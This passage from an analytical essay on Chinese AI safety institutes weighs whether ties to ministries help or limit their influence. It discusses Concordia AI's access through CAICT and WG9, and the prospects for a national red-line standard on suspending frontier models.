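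Sharper objections come up inside the system, as they did over the mandatory standard for agents. Institutes may criticise their ministries more often than their publications show, but outsiders can't credit them for criticism that was never recorded.

Defenders of the institutes reply that closeness to ministries helps their warnings get heard. Sheehan says that groups within the Chinese system have had some success in bringing safety issues to the leadership's attention. In 2025 Singer and colleagues took a speech by Xi as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing him. After Xi's speech at WAIC a year later, a leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Geopolitechs, however, judged in September 2025 that much of China's lively academic debate had little effect on policy.

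These views are easier to reconcile if one separates what leaders say from what companies have to do. Xi's speeches now include warnings about loss of control, but the tests that developers have to run do not yet cover it. Access to leaders is valuable, but they still decide what to do with the advice, and they have other priorities, such as economic growth.

No ministry runs Concordia AI, and it can publish harsher findings than CAICT, as its risk monitor shows. But it has gained access to Chinese policymaking mainly through joint work with CAICT, a framework written with the Shanghai laboratory, and membership of WG9. Defenders of ministry ties therefore have the better case on access, since even an independent group has needed state-affiliated partners.

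WG9's work will show how much influence that access brings. Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI want developers to suspend work on models that cross a red line, and both have a place in WG9, which could propose such a rule as a national standard. The developers on the drafting team would have to accept any proposal, and it would then need approval from officials who want those developers to keep up with the United States.
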